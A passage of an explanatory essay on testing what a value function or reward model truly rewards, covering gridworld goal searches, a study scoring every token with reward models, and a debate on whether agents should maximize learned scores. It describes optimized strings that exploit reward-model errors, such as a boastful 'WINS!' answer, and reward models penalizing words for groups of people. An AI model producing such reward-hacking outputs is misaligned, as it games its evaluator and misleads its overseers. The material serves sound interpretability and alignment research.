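| Start from other squares | Corner | Corner | Wall, except from the two squares next to the coin |
| Move the coin to the top left | Top left | Top right | Wall |

If networks trained from different random weights, or the members of an ensemble, all give a goal a high score, the score is probably not due to one network's starting weights. The networks can still share a mistake. For example, if the coin is always in the same corner during training, every retrained network may end up preferring the corner to the coin.

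Disagreement does not prove an error either. If two squares hold equally good coins, each network will give its highest score to whichever one it slightly overrates. A better check is to score each network's winner with the other networks. Two equally good coins should score high on all of them, while the wall image should score high on only one.

The networks used for checking should not be used in the search. When Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune searched for images that would fool the average of three classifiers, they still found some. Some meaningless goals will also pass the check by chance. If each of five independent networks has a 50% chance of giving a meaningless goal a positive score, about one in 32 such goals will get a positive score from all five.

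Comparing searches with and without a prior shows whether the highest score depends on the goal being unlike the training data. If both searches find the same goal, its score probably doesn't depend on this, but the goal could still be the corner rather than the coin. If they find different goals, the one found with the prior is more likely to be usable, although some of its features may come from the prior, as happens with optimized images.

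A prior can make an agent appear to have a preference that it doesn't have. Suppose the agent spent half its recorded time in the top right corner and divided the rest equally among the other 12 squares. If the search adds the logarithm of each square's probability to its score, the corner gains ln 12, or about 2.5 points, over every other square, even if the value function rates them all the same. Running the search without the value function's score would reveal this by showing which goals the prior favors by itself.

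Geirhos and colleagues proved that a function's maximum alone reveals very little about the rest of the function. Ranking real states shows whether the maximum fits a wider pattern. If states with a coin consistently rank above similar states without one, that is much better evidence that coins matter. But a value function that ranks real states sensibly can still fail on other goals. LEAP's heatmaps looked reasonable, yet the pixel search on the same value function returned nonsense.

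Sending the agent to the highest-scoring goal tests the value function's prediction directly. If the agent reaches the goal and collects the predicted reward, the score was right. This does not show that the agent prefers the goal, because someone else chose it. If the agent fails, the policy may be at fault rather than the score.

To learn about the agent's preferences, the engineer has to let it choose. For example, the engineer can put a second coin next to S and gradually raise its value. An agent that maximizes worth should switch to the nearby coin once it is worth more than 6.56, so the switching point measures how much the agent will give up for the distant coin. If the agent passes up a nearby coin worth 6 to walk to an empty corner, it must be attracted to the corner itself.

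Varying the start state helps to show whether a goal scores highest because of its worth to the agent or because it is close. If the same goal scores highest from many squares, closeness alone doesn't explain its score. This proves little else, since the wall image also scores highest from nearly everywhere. A top-scoring goal that always moves with the agent suggests that the score mostly measures reachability.

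The coin and corner networks give the same results on every test except the last one in the table. To tell them apart, the engineer must first suspect that the coin's usual position matters, then separate the coin from that position. This is easy in a maze with one coin, but camera images of a real room contain thousands of features that could have accompanied success during training.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

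The clearest related evidence comes from reward models for language models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open-source reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary instead of searching for a good answer. Each vocabulary has about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including words, word fragments, symbols and pieces of code.

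Scoring every token rules out search failures, because there is no starting point to bias the result, no local peak to get stuck on, and no prior. The highest-scoring token is therefore the model's true maximum over single tokens, although the score can still be wrong. Single tokens are also probably unusual inputs for networks trained on whole responses.

The highest-scoring goals mostly made sense. One model with 2 billion parameters gave its top scores to words such as "LOVE" (4.56), "felicity" (4.47) and "wonder" (4.09). Token scores averaged about −5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so these words scored far above average. But "LOVE" and "felicity" differ by only 0.09, so the group of top words is more informative than which word ranks first.

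A second model, from the same developer, favored "freedom" and "opportunity". The two models differed more in their lowest scores, which the first gave mainly to slurs and words for violence and the second mainly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for groups of people, such as "homosexuals".

Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appeared disproportionately often in the responses that people rejected during training. If so, the models learned to penalize words that merely accompanied bad responses, which is the corner network's mistake in a real system. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, since developers have published little about the training data.

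The study also includes versions of several of the tests above.

The reward models' rankings were all positively correlated but varied a lot. Models that ranked close together on a standard benchmark tended to agree more. The underlying pretrained language model had a small additional effect, so reward models seem to inherit some preferences from it. The comparison used ten different products rather than one model trained ten times, so it does not show how much random initial weights matter.

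Changing the prompt is comparable to changing the start state. Replacing "greatest" with "best" in the question barely changed the scores. Replacing it with "worst" raised the scores of negative words, as it should. But noncommittal answers such as "depends" and "impossible" scored well on both the positive and negative questions, so the two rankings were not the reverse of each other, and a high score on one question does not necessarily mean that the model rates the thing itself highly.

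**Ranking familiar items.** The researchers compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the users. Ignoring ties, two models put about 78% of pairs in the same order on average, while a model and the users agreed on about 65%.

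Looking only at each model's top-ranked item would have been misleading. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, which sounds reassuring. One ranked "Sports bra" first, and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. "Universe" ranked first among the users and 320th on average among the models. "Black people" ranked around 203rd for the users and 6,591st for the models, out of more than 7,000 items. The site's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not, so some of the disagreement may not be due to flaws in the models.

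The models also tended to give higher scores to common words. This could be partly because positive words are more common in English. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained in two of the ten models for the "best" question, five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suspect the effect comes from the pretrained language model, which learned to predict common words.

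Scoring every longer answer is impractical, because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 66 billion two-token answers. The researchers therefore used greedy coordinate gradient, which starts from some text and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the gradient to pick promising replacements. On the "greatest" question, it found answers of two and three tokens that scored 9.0 and 9.4 on the 2-billion-parameter model, about twice as high as the best single tokens. These answers consisted of "LOVE" and "LIFE" with formatting marks attached.

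Still longer answers looked more like exploited errors. For "What is the worst thing ever?", one search produced a string that ended with "This famous response WINS!" and scored 7.5 without naming anything bad. A search from a different starting text found a different answer with a slightly higher score, so at least the first search had missed the maximum. Nobody collected human ratings of these strings, so the study does not measure how far the model overrates them, but few people would prefer a boast to an answer. The single-token results were easier to interpret partly because the set of possible answers was small and fixed. A planner is similarly safer when it chooses among recorded states.

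The outputs a reward model scores highest can also differ from what a language model trained on those scores will write. Christian and colleagues found that the most likely first tokens from fine-tuned language models were mostly common words such as "The" and "A".

### Whether values must withstand maximization

Studying the highest-scoring input makes most sense if the agent itself would look for it. In his 2022 post *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argued that engineers should not build agents that do. He compares a child whose mother has made him care about working hard with a child who cares only about how his mother would evaluate his plans. The two behave alike at first, but as they get smarter, only the second has a reason to look for plans that fool his own picture of his mother's judgment.

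A follow-on essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, applies the argument to AI. An agent that cares only about a score for how many diamonds a plan will produce does not care about diamonds.

Suppose one agent uses the wall network to search all 32,768 goal images for the highest score, and picks the image of itself inside the wall. Another agent uses the same network to choose between a few routes to coins it can see. The network gives the wall image the same falsely high score in both cases, but only the first agent acts on it. The second agent's highest-scoring goal reflects how its network scores images, and is a poor guide to what the agent pursues.

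Commenters on the post objected, among other things, that planning may be too useful to give up, in which case researchers still need a way to "capture the benefits of planning without being dangerous". Turner replied, "I don't think we can or need to avoid planning per se." He was objecting to particular designs, such as those that search every possible plan for the highest score.

*AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) describes a design of this general kind. The agent simulates the results of many action plans, calculates the utility of each and carries out the best.

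Another commenter, Wei Dai, argued that competition favors strong search, because if someone else's agent maximizes and yours does not, "your AI will lose a fair fight". Turner called this "exactly backwards", because a maximizer wastes effort defending its evaluations against its own search. He argued that a sensible agent would exclude large parts of the space of plans from its search and decide what was worth thinking about.

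Dai then asked whether such an agent would still be maximizing over the remaining plans. Turner conceded that it might find a bad plan with a high score, but said the size of the risk matters and people usually consider about three plans at most. The highest-scoring of three options is usually overrated far less than the highest-scoring of half a million, which partly supports Turner's argument.

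Even a short list of candidate goals can be the result of extensive earlier selection. A manager network in a hierarchical agent may propose only one goal at a time, but training has already pushed it toward goals with high predicted value. If those predictions were wrong, the manager may have learned to propose overrated goals, even without any search at decision time.

Another argument for Turner's side is that an agent able to reason about its own thinking would avoid a search it expected to mislead it. One commenter pointed out that a simple maximizer predicts the results of carrying out a given plan, but not the results of choosing plans by a given method. An agent that predicted both could foresee that an exhaustive search would return a plan it wrongly rated highly, and choose another method.

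Dai offered people as a counterexample, since they can reflect on their own thinking yet still fall for scams and join cults. Turner answered that most of these cases involve someone else trying to deceive the victim. Dai replied that many strange ideologies come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions. He added that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and so encounter as many dangerous ideas. Turner accepted that such ideas might be more common than he had thought, but he did not accept this as a defense of designs that actively look for them.

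Another commenter thought the dispute rested on a misunderstanding, because maximizing over uncertain estimates just selects noise. The commenter said a practical planner would use something closer to softmax, the exponentially weighted random choice behind the softer version of best-of-n. The commenter also expected small mistakes in an agent's values to matter less in long-range plans, because growing uncertainty would lead agents with different values to all try to keep their options open.

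Dai answered that softmax makes almost the same choice as maximization when one option's estimated value is far above the rest. At a temperature of 1, softmax would choose the wall image, which scored 9.5, about 19 times as often as the corner, which scored 6.56. If the wall image had scored 6.6, softmax would choose the two about equally often. Softmax therefore limits the damage from small errors in the estimates but not from large ones.

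Turner's argument works best against arbitrary errors like the wall image and does much less to address the corner network. An agent that values reaching the corner, as another agent might value coins, would find no mistake by reflecting on its own planning, because going there is right by its own standards. Turner agrees that an agent with bad values would be dangerous. The disagreement is over whether giving an agent good values is easier than building a score that no search can exploit, and the exchange contains no experiments that could settle it.

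*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR AI, 2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a learned model if it optimizes the model's output, and less likely if its goal is largely independent of that output. The risk also grows with the computing power available to find an exploit. By this standard, LEAP's value function is vulnerable because the planner optimizes its predictions. The evaluator that Zhao and colleagues added to Skipper is less vulnerable, since Skipper chooses goals mainly for their expected reward and uses the evaluator to avoid infeasible ones.

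Engineers working with today's goal-conditioned planners can test a goal without settling the general dispute. They can run the agent's own planner, with its usual constraints and number of samples, and check whether it returns that goal. If the planner does return it, the goal predicts what the agent will try to do, even if the score is an error. If only a much stronger search finds the goal, it is poor evidence of what the agent pursues now, though it reveals a weakness that could matter once the agent has more computing power.
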